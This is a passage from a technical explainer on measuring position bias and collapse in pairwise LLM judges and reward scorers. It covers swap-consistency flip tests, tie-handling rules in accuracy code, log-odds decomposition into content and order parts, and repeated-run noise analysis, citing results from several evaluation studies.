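They set pairwise evaluation aside, saying that it produces "inherently balanced labels", so accuracy is suitable. This holds only if whoever builds the test set balances the slots, by randomising the order or by showing every pair both ways. Every pair without a tie has one winner and one loser, but a joint comparer has to predict which slot holds the winner, and pairwise comparison doesn't by itself put half the winners in each slot. The 700/300 test set, for example, is pairwise but has unbalanced labels. When the slots are balanced, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and it is enough to show that a constant comparer is no better than chance.

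### Comparing two models

Joint comparers are often used to judge whether a new model beats an old one. This setting has no correct labels, only a win rate, so neither accuracy nor balanced accuracy can be computed.

Suppose the evaluation script always puts the new model's answer first. A comparer that always outputs "first" would then give the new model 1,000 wins in 1,000 comparisons, even if the new model were a copy of the old one or much worse than it.

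The usual remedy for this false win is to randomise the slots. In 1,000 comparisons, the new model's answer then comes first about 500 times and wins, and comes second about 500 times and loses. The reported win rate is about 50 per cent, whichever model is better. The 95 per cent margin of error is about three points either way, so a developer could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the two models are equally good. More comparisons would narrow the margin and make that conclusion look better supported.

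The formula from Collot and colleagues shows what randomisation does in general. Let x now be the share of prompts on which the new model's answer is really better, t the chance that the comparer says "first" when the first answer is better, and f the chance that it says "first" when the second is better. If the new model is always first, its reported win rate is t·x + f·(1 − x), as before. If the slots are random, averaging over the two orders gives:

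reported win rate = ½ + J·(x − ½)

Randomisation therefore removes the advantage of the favoured slot, but the measured difference is still only J times the real one. For a comparer that always answers "first", J is 0, so the measured difference is zero and the result looks like a draw. This false draw can hide a regression as easily as an improvement, and it may attract less attention than a win rate of 100 per cent.

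If the script for a randomised comparison recorded which model came first on each prompt, a developer can detect the fault from the existing data. They can compute the new model's win rate separately for the prompts where it came first and those where it came second. If the two figures are 100 and 0 per cent, the overall figure of 50 per cent reflects only the order and can't be used to compare the models.

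### Measured accuracy in each order

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* shows how much the order of the images in a test set's pairs can matter. It tested three general vision-language models as judges on HPDv3, a collection of human preferences between images made from the same prompt. Each judge saw every test pair twice, once in the benchmark's original order, called forward, and once with the images swapped.

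The study also gave the judges rubrics, which are written criteria that a model derived from labelled pairs. A guided version added human-curated examples of preferences, with reasons.

| Judge | Forward accuracy (%) | Reverse accuracy (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5 | 49.9 | 67.2 |
| with rubric | 86.0 | 54.4 | 70.2 |
| with guided rubric | 90.1 | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.7 | 56.1 | 72.4 |
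| with rubric | 90.2 | 62.0 | 76.1 |
| with guided rubric | 93.4 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 61.5 | 76.6 |
| with rubric | 92.2 | 64.4 | 78.3 |
| with guided rubric | 95.2 | 86.3 | 90.8 |

None of these judges had collapsed. If a judge always chose the same slot, its forward and reverse accuracies would add up to 100 per cent, but even the weakest judge's accuracies add up to 134.4 per cent. These judges show only position bias, but it is large enough to change conclusions.

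The study's main results average accuracy over the two orders. By that measure, none of the three judges without a rubric beats HPSv3, a scalar scorer trained on human preferences, which scored 76.9 per cent. On forward accuracy alone, all three would appear to beat it, Gemini 3.1 Pro by almost 15 points.

A forward-only test would also have undervalued the improvement from the guided rubric. For Qwen3-VL-8B it raised forward accuracy by only 5.6 points, but it raised the average by 17.8, because most of the gain came in the reverse order. The average itself is lenient, since a pair that the judge gets right in only one order counts as half right. (For Qwen3-VL-8B without a rubric, the share of pairs right in both orders could be anywhere from 34.4 to 49.9 per cent.)

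The gaps also suggest that HPDv3's original order puts the preferred image in the same slot much more often than not. If a judge's accuracy depends only on which slot holds the better image, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracies for the two slots add up to 153.2 per cent. Neither can exceed 100 per cent, so they differ by at most 46.8 points. If a share q of the preferred images come first in the original order, the gap between forward and reverse accuracy is (2q − 1) times the difference between the slot accuracies. A gap of 30.2 points therefore requires at least 82 per cent of the preferred images to be in the same slot. A likely explanation is that the test files list the preferred image first.

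For the same reason, the gap between forward and reverse accuracy is an unreliable measure of position bias. It depends on how the test set is arranged as well as on the evaluator. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* uses this gap as its main measure of positional instability and notes that an unbiased evaluator would have equal accuracy in both orders. That is correct, but a biased evaluator can also have equal accuracy. On a set with balanced slots, an evaluator that always answers "first" scores 50 per cent in both orders, a gap of zero. On the 700/300 set, the same evaluator scores 70 and 30 per cent, a gap of 40 points.

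The averages can also be used to estimate the win rate in a comparison between two models. The two orders together balance the slots, so the average is a balanced accuracy, and J is twice the average minus one. J is 0.344 for Qwen3-VL-8B without a rubric. Suppose a new image model were really better on 60 per cent of prompts. If the judge made errors at the same rates as on HPDv3, the measured win rate with randomised slots would be about 53.4 per cent.

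### Ties between equal scores

A scalar scorer has no slots to favour, but a constant one raises a different problem. If every answer gets a score of 1.3, every pair is a tie, and its accuracy depends entirely on how the code treats ties:

| Rule for counting a pair as correct | Accuracy of a constant scorer |
|---|---|
| Preferred score is greater than the other | 0% |
| Preferred score is greater than or equal to the other | 100% |
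| Ties count as half correct | 50% |
| Code drops ties first | undefined, since no pairs remain |

In many programming languages, the first two rules differ by a single character. A programmer can also choose between them by accident, for example by putting the preferred score first in an array and asking for the position of the larger one. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, returns the first position when values are equal, so every tie counts as correct.

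Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for the reward trainer in its TRL library, defines a correct prediction as one where the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one, so a constant scorer gets 0 per cent. It also gets 0 per cent in LlamaFactory (2025), another widely used training toolkit, whose accuracy code requires a strictly higher score and averages over all pairs. Earlier TRL code instead dropped tied pairs and issued a warning with the number dropped. In a test with one correct pair, one incorrect pair and one tie, it returned 50 per cent. Anyone comparing accuracy figures across versions or toolkits should therefore check how the installed code handles ties.

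An accuracy of 0 per cent would probably prompt a developer to look for a bug, so the strict rule is the safer default. But it catches only exact ties. If numerical noise makes the scores differ slightly at random, all four rules give about 50 per cent, and the result again looks like the effect of a hard task. Ties can also come from rounding. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in training, scores of 10.01 and 10.02 both become 10, so the strict rule can count a correct ranking as an error.

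TRL also logs the minimum, mean and maximum score and the average margin, which is the preferred score minus the rejected one. For a constant scorer, the first three are equal and the margin is zero. An average margin of zero doesn't prove that the scorer is constant, because large positive and negative margins can cancel. A wide range between the minimum and maximum doesn't rule out ties on every pair, as in the earlier case of prompts so long that both answers are cut off. The spread of the margins across pairs distinguishes cancelling margins from ties on every pair, because it is zero only when every pair has the same margin.

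## Running the flip test

The flip test shows the evaluator every pair in both orders, so each winner appears once in each slot, however the test file is arranged. This doubles the number of runs, but the test's main measure, swap consistency, needs no labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested judges this way on 650 questions without human annotation, comparing six answers to each question in all 15 pairings.

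### The procedure

1. Draw pairs that the evaluator did not see in training, in either order. Ai and colleagues, who also fine-tuned a judge of their own, divided their data by source question before they made swapped copies of the training pairs. Otherwise a test pair could have been the mirror image of a training pair.
2. Run the evaluator on each pair in both orders and keep everything else the same, including the instructions, the slot labels and the decoding settings. Start each run in a fresh context, so that the evaluator can't read its first verdict before giving the second.
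3. Translate each verdict from a slot into a candidate. "First" means *a* in the first run and *b* in the second. A tie stays a tie.
4. Count outputs without a valid verdict separately, for each order.
5. Store the log-odds behind each verdict where the evaluator provides them.

In pseudocode, with w as the labelled winner:

```
for each held-out pair (a, b) with label w:
    out1 = evaluate(first = a, second = b)
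    out2 = evaluate(first = b, second = a)
    save both outputs and their log-odds

    v1 = parse(out1)    # first, second, tie or invalid
    v2 = parse(out2)
    if v1 is invalid: invalid_forward += 1
    if v2 is invalid: invalid_reverse += 1
    if v1 or v2 is invalid: go to the next pair

    c1 = a if v1 is first, b if v1 is second, else tie
    c2 = b if v2 is first, a if v2 is second, else tie

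    valid += 1
    if c1 == c2: consistent += 1
    if c1 == w and c2 == w: correct_both += 1
```

For the rhyme pair, an evaluator that answers "first" and then "second" has chosen "soon, loon" both times, so the pair counts as consistent. An equivalent check codes a win for the first slot as 1, a win for the second as −1 and a tie as 0. The pair is consistent if the score after the flip is the negative of the score before it.

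The code around the evaluator can spoil the test. Some evaluation scripts shuffle the candidates or already average over both orders, so the test measures the script. Code that shortens long prompts from the end cuts whichever candidate comes second, so the evaluator receives different text in the two runs. A cache that ignores order will return the first verdict again. Reading a few prompts exactly as the evaluator receives them will reveal shuffling and truncation.

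Running each comparison in only one order halves the number of runs, but position bias can then distort the results even when the order looks arbitrary. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which each judge compared every pair of candidates once, with the earlier-listed candidate always in the first slot. The listing order had almost nothing to do with quality. Yet when a prompt had four candidates, one judge (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) selected the last-listed candidate 44.6 per cent of the time, and another (Nemotron) selected the first-listed 67.5 per cent of the time. Without a position effect, both figures would have been about 25 per cent.

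### Outputs without a verdict

An evaluator that writes text may fail to give a valid verdict because it runs out of tokens or discusses both candidates without choosing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs lack a valid verdict in at least one order, and that the verdicts agree on 810 of the other 900. Swap consistency is 90 per cent if those pairs are left out, and 81 per cent if they count as flips.

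*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts an invalid output in either order as a flip, but leaves the pair out of its probability measures. For one judge, Qwen3.6, averaging over the two orders appeared to reduce accuracy significantly. The loss came from 67 pairs that the judge got right in the original order but for which it produced no valid output in the swapped order. Anyone who publishes a swap consistency should therefore also give the number of invalid outputs for each order. A much higher rate of invalid outputs in one order than in the other is also an order effect.

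The parser should not guess a missing choice. Ai and colleagues accept an output only if it is valid JSON with an explicit choice for every question, and they never infer a choice from the written explanation. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges of whether a solution is correct, is more permissive. It tries six patterns in turn, from a boxed verdict down to the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text, and returns "Undefined" if nothing matches.

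That last resort would be risky for pairs. An evaluator that discusses response A and then response B will often mention B last, whichever it prefers, so a parser that takes the last letter could make a working evaluator's output order-only. A parser that defaults to "first" on failure could do the same. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) look for explicit phrases such as "the answer is X" because their judges name both responses repeatedly while reasoning.

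### The measures and their expected values

In the terms of the pseudocode, swap consistency is consistent / valid, swap error is the remainder, and both-order accuracy is correct_both / valid.

Forward minus reverse accuracy is unreliable when "forward" means the order in the test file, as it did for HPDv3. But with results for both orders, a developer can redefine "forward" as the order with the winner in the first slot, so that the difference measures only the evaluator. The table uses this definition and assumes that every pair has a labelled winner.

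| Evaluator | Swap consistency | Swap error | Average accuracy over both orders | Both-order accuracy | Forward minus reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Always first | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100 points |
| Always tie | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 points |
| Consistently wrong | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

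The fair coin has four equally likely results on each pair: first-first, first-second, second-first and second-second. In the two mixed results, the same candidate wins in both orders, so consistency is 50 per cent. The winner is the right candidate in only one of these two, so both-order accuracy is 25 per cent.

Average accuracy can't distinguish the coin from the evaluator that always answers "first", since both score 50 per cent, but swap consistency can. An evaluator that always declares a tie is perfectly consistent, so detecting it requires a separate check. An evaluator that always picks the loser is also perfectly consistent, because antisymmetry doesn't depend on being right. These last two evaluators have identical rows in the table, but counting their verdicts distinguishes them.

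Without ties, a pair that flips is right in exactly one order, so average accuracy equals both-order accuracy plus half the swap error. A reader can work out any one of the three from the other two.

Some systems use a verdict only when it is the same in both orders. *Rehearse* (2026) does this to predict which modifications will work in automated research. It calls the share of pairs that receive a verdict "coverage" and the accuracy on those pairs "selective accuracy". Without ties or invalid outputs, coverage equals swap consistency, and both-order accuracy is coverage times selective accuracy. Selective accuracy therefore means little without coverage. *Rehearse* reports a selective accuracy of 84.2 per cent for its own method, which at a coverage of 60 per cent, for example, would give a both-order accuracy of about 51 per cent.

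When an evaluator can declare ties, 50 per cent is no longer the chance level for swap consistency. *mimeo* (2026) points out that the level depends on how often the judge uses wins, losses and ties. Suppose an evaluator ignores its input and draws each verdict at random, answering "first" with probability f, "second" with probability s and "tie" with probability t. The two verdicts are consistent if they are first-second, second-first or tie-tie:

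chance consistency = 2fs + t²

If verdicts are split equally among "first", "second" and ties, the formula gives a consistency of 33 per cent. If they are 10 per cent "first", 10 per cent "second" and 80 per cent ties, it gives 66 per cent. A developer can put the observed shares into the formula and compare the result with the measured consistency.

Swap consistency also does not show the direction of the flips. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes primacy, where the judge picks the first slot in both orders, from recency, where it picks the second slot in both orders. If the evaluator never declares a tie, forward minus reverse accuracy equals the share of primacy pairs minus the share of recency pairs. The two shares can cancel, so an evaluator that picks the first slot in both orders on half of the pairs and the second slot in both orders on the other half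 has a difference of zero and a swap consistency of zero.

This could well happen, because Shi and colleagues found that the same judge could favour the first slot on one task and the second on another. They combine the two kinds of flip into a score from −1 (entirely primacy) to 1 (entirely recency), where zero can mean either no flips or balanced flips. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) uses a simpler measure, the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot. This share should be 50 per cent when every pair appears in both orders, but primacy and recency flips cancel out here too. It is safer to report the two counts separately.

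### Content and order in the log-odds

A verdict records only which side won. The log-odds also record by how much, and with both orders available, a little algebra separates the effect of the content from the effect of the order. As before, g(a, b) is the log-odds that the first slot is better when *a* is in it. Then:

content part = (g(a, b) − g(b, a)) / 2

order part = (g(a, b) + g(b, a)) / 2

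Only the content part changes sign when the candidates change places. The order part is the δ of the rhyme example.

Suppose an evaluator gives the first slot a probability of 0.90 when *a* is there and 0.80 when *b* is there. The log-odds are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197 and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386, so:

content part = (2.197 − 1.386) / 2 = 0.405

order part = (2.197 + 1.386) / 2 = 1.79

The logistic function turns 0.405 into 0.60, so without the order effect the evaluator would prefer *a* with 60 per cent probability. An order part of 1.79 corresponds to odds of 6 to 1. If this part were the same for every pair, the evaluator would give the first slot a probability of about 86 per cent even when both slots held the same text.

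This evaluator picks the first slot in both orders, so its verdicts on this pair match those of an evaluator that ignores the candidates and always picks the first slot. Its log-odds, however, show a weak preference between the candidates. An evaluator that gave the first slot 0.90 in both orders would have a content part of zero. The same candidate wins in both orders only when the content part is larger in absolute value than the order part.

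This division works for any table of comparisons made in both orders. *Noisy Nonreciprocal Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) divides a matrix of pairwise comparisons in the same way and takes the ranking from the half that changes sign when the two items are swapped. Interpreting the other half as position bias requires assuming that the effects of content and position add in the log-odds. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) and *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) both assume this, with a single order term for each judge. If a single term is right, the order part should be about the same for every pair, which a developer can check from its spread.

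*BayesJudge* also includes a short proof that running only one order cannot separate preference from bias. Under its model, a single run gives only the sum of the two. In the example, a developer who ran only the first order would see log-odds of 2.197, which could come from a strong preference for *a* with no bias or from a strong bias with no preference.

*BayesJudge* writes both log-odds for the same candidate, whereas the formulas above write them for the first slot. In the example, the log-odds of *a* are 2.197 in the first order and −1.386 in the second. Under the *BayesJudge* convention, the content part is half the sum of these values and the order part is half the difference. Mixing the conventions swaps the two parts, so a badly biased evaluator appears to have a strong preference and little bias.

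If candidate *a* has a probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.20 in the other, averaging the probabilities gives 0.55, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 0.60. Both methods always choose the same winner for a pair, but averaging the probabilities understates the preference when there is an order effect. Cai and colleagues show that the averaged probabilities generally don't fit a Bradley-Terry model even when the judge's underlying preferences do, so the averaged log-odds are the better input for a ranking.

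Cai and colleagues also prove that one can estimate the order term without showing any pair twice. Three comparisons are enough, with *a* shown before *b*, *b* before *c*, and *c* before *a*. If each candidate has a fixed strength, the strengths cancel when the three log-odds are added, leaving three times the order term. This saves runs, but a joint comparer whose preferences form a cycle could produce the same total without any position bias. Running each pair in both orders avoids this ambiguity.

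If only verdicts are available, the same arithmetic can be applied to their averages. Gondara and colleagues coded verdicts from +2 (strongly for the first slot) to −2 (strongly for the second) and had each judge compare 500 candidates with a fixed reference answer in both orders. The average order part was −0.33 for both DeepSeek and a Qwen model, which favoured the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron, which favoured the first. Comparisons of an answer with itself supported the result. DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie in more than 95 per cent of these, but Nemotron did so in only 42.3 per cent, and its other verdicts mostly favoured the first slot.

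The average content part does not measure skill. Even an excellent evaluator will average near zero if *a* is the better candidate in half of the pairs, because its positive and negative preferences cancel. Gondara and colleagues instead correlated the content part on each item with the quality gap in GPT-4's scores. The correlation was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and 0.10 for Nemotron.

### Reading log-odds from a judge that writes

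A comparer with a classification layer outputs its log-odds, or something that converts to them directly. For a language model that answers with a letter, the log-odds are the difference between the model's raw scores for the two letters. Saving this difference is better than saving the probabilities, because a probability that rounds to 1 has infinite log-odds. As *GYROval* (2026) notes, commercial interfaces rarely expose token probabilities, so this part of the test is often possible only for models the developer runs.

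A language model gives every token a score, including the two letters, even when it was about to begin its reply with something else. Code that compares the two letters' scores at the first position therefore always returns a verdict, whether or not the judge had reached one. Villuri and colleagues measured the consequences with five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models for exactly one character and switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models.

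On 924 pairs, the Qwen3 judges would not have opened with a verdict in both orders. Forcing a verdict by reading the letter scores anyway produced a flip on 89.7 per cent of these pairs, compared with 47.5 per cent when the judges could write out an answer first. In 827 of the 829 forced flips, the judge chose the first slot both times. How the verdict is read can therefore make a judge look much closer to collapse than it is. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since it changed by less than one point in seven of the ten combinations of model, benchmark and labels.

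The remedy is to check whether the most likely first token, out of the whole vocabulary, is one of the permitted verdicts. Villuri and colleagues call this compliance. With Qwen3-8B and the labels X and Y, compliance was 100 per cent on one benchmark and 50.6 per cent on another. Changing the labels to 1 and 2 raised it from 50.6 to 67.6 per cent on the second benchmark. Where a judge doesn't comply, they recommend letting it write its answer and reading the verdict from the text.

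Even when a judge complies, its first letter may not be its final verdict. On up to 5.5 per cent of compliant pairs, depending on the model, the judge began with one letter and then argued for the other. An evaluator trained to output only a letter should almost always comply, but the check takes so little effort that it is worth running anyway.

### Slot, letter and wording

In the usual prompt, the first slot is labelled A and the second is labelled B. The flip test exchanges the two texts and leaves the labels where they are, so an evaluator that always answers "A" might favour the first slot or the letter A. Either way it fails the test. The distinction matters to someone looking for the cause, and two more presentations will reveal it, with the label B on the first slot:

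| Presentation | Evaluator that favours the first slot | Evaluator that favours the letter A | Evaluator that prefers *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* first as A, *b* second as B | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *b* first as A, *a* second as B | *b* | *b* | *a* |
| *a* first as B, *b* second as A | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| *b* first as B, *a* second as A | *b* | *a* | *a* |

The ordinary flip test consists of the first two rows, where the two biased evaluators give the same answers.

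Research on multiple-choice questions, which have the same problem, has found bias toward both option letters and positions. *GYROval* cites earlier work in which the letters mattered more than the positions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, found that positions mattered more. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), letters and positions moved together, and the paper notes that its design can't separate their effects.

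The options may also differ in wording, such as "positive" and "negative", and each additional two-way factor doubles the number of prompts. *GYROval* describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia with five such factors, which gave 32 versions of the prompt. GPT-4 chose one slot up to 91.67 per cent of the time, and Brucks and Toubia could remove the bias only by combining all 32 versions.

A routine test should use only the format in which the evaluator will work, in two orders. The other presentations can wait until something fails. An evaluator trained on one fixed format may behave strangely when B comes before A simply because the format is unfamiliar, so a failure in the last two rows of the table is weaker evidence than a failure in the first two.

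### The letter B in Llama 2

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, tracked a bias through a series of such exchanges. Their judge was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, prompted to classify one film review at a time. The model is old and was not trained on pairwise labels, so its error rates don't indicate how often current evaluators err, but the diagnostic method applies to any evaluator that chooses between labelled options.

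Papadatos and Freedman wanted to study when a model agrees with people who are clearly wrong, so they first had to establish that the model could recognise the right answer. They used 10,000 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, half positive and half negative. They asked the model whether each snippet was negative or positive and listed two choices, "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive". The prompt ended with the start of a reply, up to an opening bracket, so that the next token would be a letter. They then compared the model's scores for A and B.

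The model answered "(B) Positive" almost every time, so it classified all the positive snippets correctly but only 15 per cent of the negative ones. Because the classes were equal in size, overall accuracy was 57.5 per cent, which could have been mistaken for the score of a weak but working classifier.

Two familiar human biases could explain this: a preference for positive answers or a preference for whatever was read last. To decide between them, Papadatos and Freedman swapped the wording, so that the choices became "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative". The model now tended to answer "(B) Negative", which ruled out a preference for positive answers. A developer who stopped here would have wrongly concluded that the model preferred the last option.

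They next exchanged the lines, putting B above A, and tried this with both wordings:

| First line | Second line | Answer the model favoured |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Negative | (B) Positive | (B) Positive |
| (A) Positive | (B) Negative | (B) Negative |
| (B) Positive | (A) Negative | (B) Positive |
| (B) Negative | (A) Positive | (B) Negative |

The model favoured the answer labelled B all four times. That answer was positive twice and negative twice, and it was on the first line twice and the second line twice. The model was less confident when B came first, which Papadatos and Freedman attributed to the unusual layout. They could not explain the preference for B.

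The last exchange replaced the letters, making the choices "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". The model then classified 75 per cent of the positive snippets and 96 per cent of the negative ones correctly, and overall accuracy rose to 85.5 per cent.

The original prompt listed the negative option first and the final prompt listed the positive option first, so the line order changed along with the letters. The four earlier prompts make it unlikely that line order explains much of the improvement. But the final classifier still did 21 points better on negative snippets than on positive ones, and this lean could come from the negative option's position on the second line, the letter N or the word "Negative". Running the final prompt again with "(N) Negative" on the first line would show whether line order contributes.

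## Telling collapse from ordinary position bias and noise

An evaluator that always answers "first" has a swap consistency of 0 per cent, and a perfect one has 100 per cent. Most evaluators score in between, and the same score can have different causes. A consistency of 20 per cent might come from an evaluator that ignores most of its inputs, or from one that reads every pair but strongly favours one slot. Random variation between runs also lowers the figure.

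### A partial collapse

Suppose an evaluator judges correctly on 20 per cent of pairs and answers "first" on the other 80 per cent, whatever they contain. Suppose also that the test file puts the better candidate first in 70 per cent of pairs of both kinds. Then:

forward accuracy = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%

reverse accuracy = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%

swap consistency = 20%

A developer who ran only the file's own order would see 76 per cent and might well approve the evaluator.

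Suppose a second evaluator ignores the candidates and answers "first" at random 88.7 per cent of the time. Its two verdicts on a pair pick the same candidate with probability 2 × 0.887 × 0.113, which is also 20 per cent.

| Measure | Judges 20% of pairs, "first" on the rest | Random, "first" 88.7% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Swap consistency | 20% | 20% |
| Forward accuracy | 76% | 65.5% |
| Reverse accuracy | 44% | 34.5% |
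| Both-order accuracy | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy on the consistent pairs | 100% | 50% |

The last row shows the clearest difference between the two evaluators. When they pick the same candidate in both orders, the first is always right and the second is right only half the time. So if labels are available, a low consistency score should always be reported with the accuracy on the pairs where the evaluator picked the same candidate in both orders.

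Some papers publish only the two accuracies. If there are no ties, their sum minus 100 is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders minus the share judged wrongly in both. Here the difference is 20 points for the first evaluator and zero for the second.

A third kind of evaluator is harder to tell from the first, partly collapsed kind. It reads every pair but favours the first slot so strongly that only the clearest 20 per cent of differences outweigh the bias. On the same test set, the two could give identical verdicts. Stored log-odds may distinguish them, because on the flipped pairs the partly collapsed evaluator has a content part near zero, while the biased one has a small content part that usually favours the better candidate. Without log-odds, the developer has to look at how consistency changes with pair difficulty.

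### How many pairs to run

Very few pairs are enough to detect total collapse. If the true consistency is c, the chance that none of n pairs is consistent is (1 − c)^n. With 20 pairs, this chance falls to 5 per cent at c = 0.139, so finding no consistent pair in 20 puts a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound of about 14 per cent on the consistency. The partly collapsed evaluator above would produce this result about once in 87 tests, and a fair coin would produce it about once in a million.

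Measuring an intermediate consistency rate takes many more pairs. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a consistency rate c measured on n pairs is 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n), so estimating a rate of 70 per cent to within 5 points takes about 320 pairs. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes about 1,300. If 14 of 20 pairs are consistent, a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 48 to 85 per cent, which is compatible with both random choice and a fairly good evaluator.

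These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* builds 15 pairs from six answers to each question, so one confusing answer affects five pairs. In a design like that, a developer should compute the interval by resampling whole questions, and add more questions before adding more pairs per question.

### Repeating the same order

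An evaluator that samples its output can change its verdict even when the order stays the same. Running each order twice shows how much of the swap error comes from this randomness.

For one pair, let u be the probability that the evaluator picks *a* when *a* is first, and v the probability that it picks *a* when *a* is second. Two runs in the first order disagree with probability 2u(1 − u), and two runs in the second order with probability 2v(1 − v). One run in each order gives different winners with probability u(1 − v) + v(1 − u). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves a simple remainder:

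swap disagreement = average same-order disagreement + (u − v)²

The squared term is what order contributes. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.6, the same-order disagreements are 0.18 and 0.48, which average 0.33. The swap disagreement is 0.42, so order adds only 0.09, and an evaluator with the same noise but no order effect would still flip often on this pair. The equation also holds for averages over a whole test set. If an evaluator has a swap error of 30 per cent and a same-order disagreement of 12 per cent, order accounts for 18 percentage points.

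*The Coin Flip Judge?* had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at the default temperature. A question's flip rate is the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict. The mean flip rate was 13.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were 4 and 6 per cent. A few questions accounted for most of the instability. Each judge's flip rate exceeded 20 per cent on eight questions, and the highest rate was 56 per cent.

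A flip rate isn't directly comparable with a swap error, because it measures how often runs differ from the majority verdict, not how often two runs disagree with each other. If the flip rate is f, two runs disagree with probability at least 2f(1 − f). Applying this bound to the published flip rate for each question gives an average disagreement of at least 18 per cent for both judges.

Subtracting that 18 per cent from a swap error would be a mistake, though, because the flip rates mix noise with position. The paper's formal definition of consistency holds the order of the answers fixed, but the experiment randomised the order from trial to trial. A judge that always picks the first slot would therefore have a flip rate near 50 per cent if the analysis records which answer won, but zero if it records which slot won.

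The same problem affects the paper's evidence of position bias. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 21 of 29 questions, which the paper interprets as a preference for the first slot. But the paper describes "A" both as the response shown first and as the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the judge may have been favouring its own answers, as the paper acknowledges.

At temperature zero, with ten trials per question, the flip rates fell to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent. The paper attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences between calls to the provider's servers. If these trials also randomised the order, position bias could have caused some of them. Running five trials in each order and analysing them separately would have helped to distinguish the two causes with the same number of calls.

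*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* offers indirect evidence that noise can be a small part of total inconsistency. The paper's inconsistency score explicitly combines position bias and randomness, but the paper also reports ten repeated evaluations with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The score's standard deviation across those runs was about 0.15 percentage points. It would have been about 0.5 points if the runs covered all 9,750 pairs and chance alone had decided whether each pair was consistent. This suggests that most of the inconsistent pairs were inconsistent every time, as an order effect would produce. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the calculation treats the pairs as independent.

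### Which slot the flips favour

The direction of the flips is another clue, and checking it requires no extra runs. If order has no effect on a pair, u equals v, and the evaluator is as likely to pick the first slot twice as the second slot twice. Noise alone therefore splits the flips about evenly. If at least 15 of 20 flips favour the same slot, noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, about 4 per cent of the time.

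An even split doesn't rule out an order effect, because an evaluator may favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) observed the favoured slot reverse between two tasks. They had six small and medium-sized models compare texts in both orders, using two collections: CLEAR (school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding) and ASAP 2.0 (student essays with human grades). The first slot was favoured in 97 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's flips on CLEAR but only 3 per cent on the essays. For two Ministral models, the share fell from 89 per cent to 2 per cent.

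If a developer pooled equal numbers of flips from the two tasks, GPT-5.4-mini would show an almost 50-50 split and look merely noisy. Repeating each pair in the same order would expose the mistake, because the term (u − v)² is never negative, so it can't cancel across pairs.

Shi and colleagues report swap consistency, which they call "position consistency", and a score for primacy and recency, which they call "preference fairness". If an evaluator changes its verdict on half the pairs when their order is swapped, and those changes favor the first and second positions equally often, it has poor consistency but perfect fairness. Its flips need to be checked separately on each task before anyone calls them noise.

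### What recent judges score

Llama 3 8B's inconsistency of 76.2 per cent in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* must be at least partly due to an order effect. With three possible verdicts and no order effect, two independent runs agree at least a third of the time, so noise alone can't produce inconsistency above 67 per cent. The rates for the small Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (44.4 and 25.3 per cent) could come from either noise or an order effect, although the repeated runs with the same Qwen model suggest an order effect.

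Inconsistency depends heavily on the difficulty of the pairs. The study has an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from a single model. Inconsistency was roughly three times as high on the hard set, where the answers were close in quality. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Human judges had an inconsistency of 33.2 per cent on complex tasks, so 0 per cent is not a realistic standard for hard pairs.

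Ai and colleagues tested eight frontier judges on pairs that differ only in the placement of an advertisement, and found a mean swap error of 31.4 per cent. The mean was 28.9 per cent when a label marked the advertisement as sponsored and 33.9 per cent without the label. The label may have reduced the error by giving the judges something more definite to compare.

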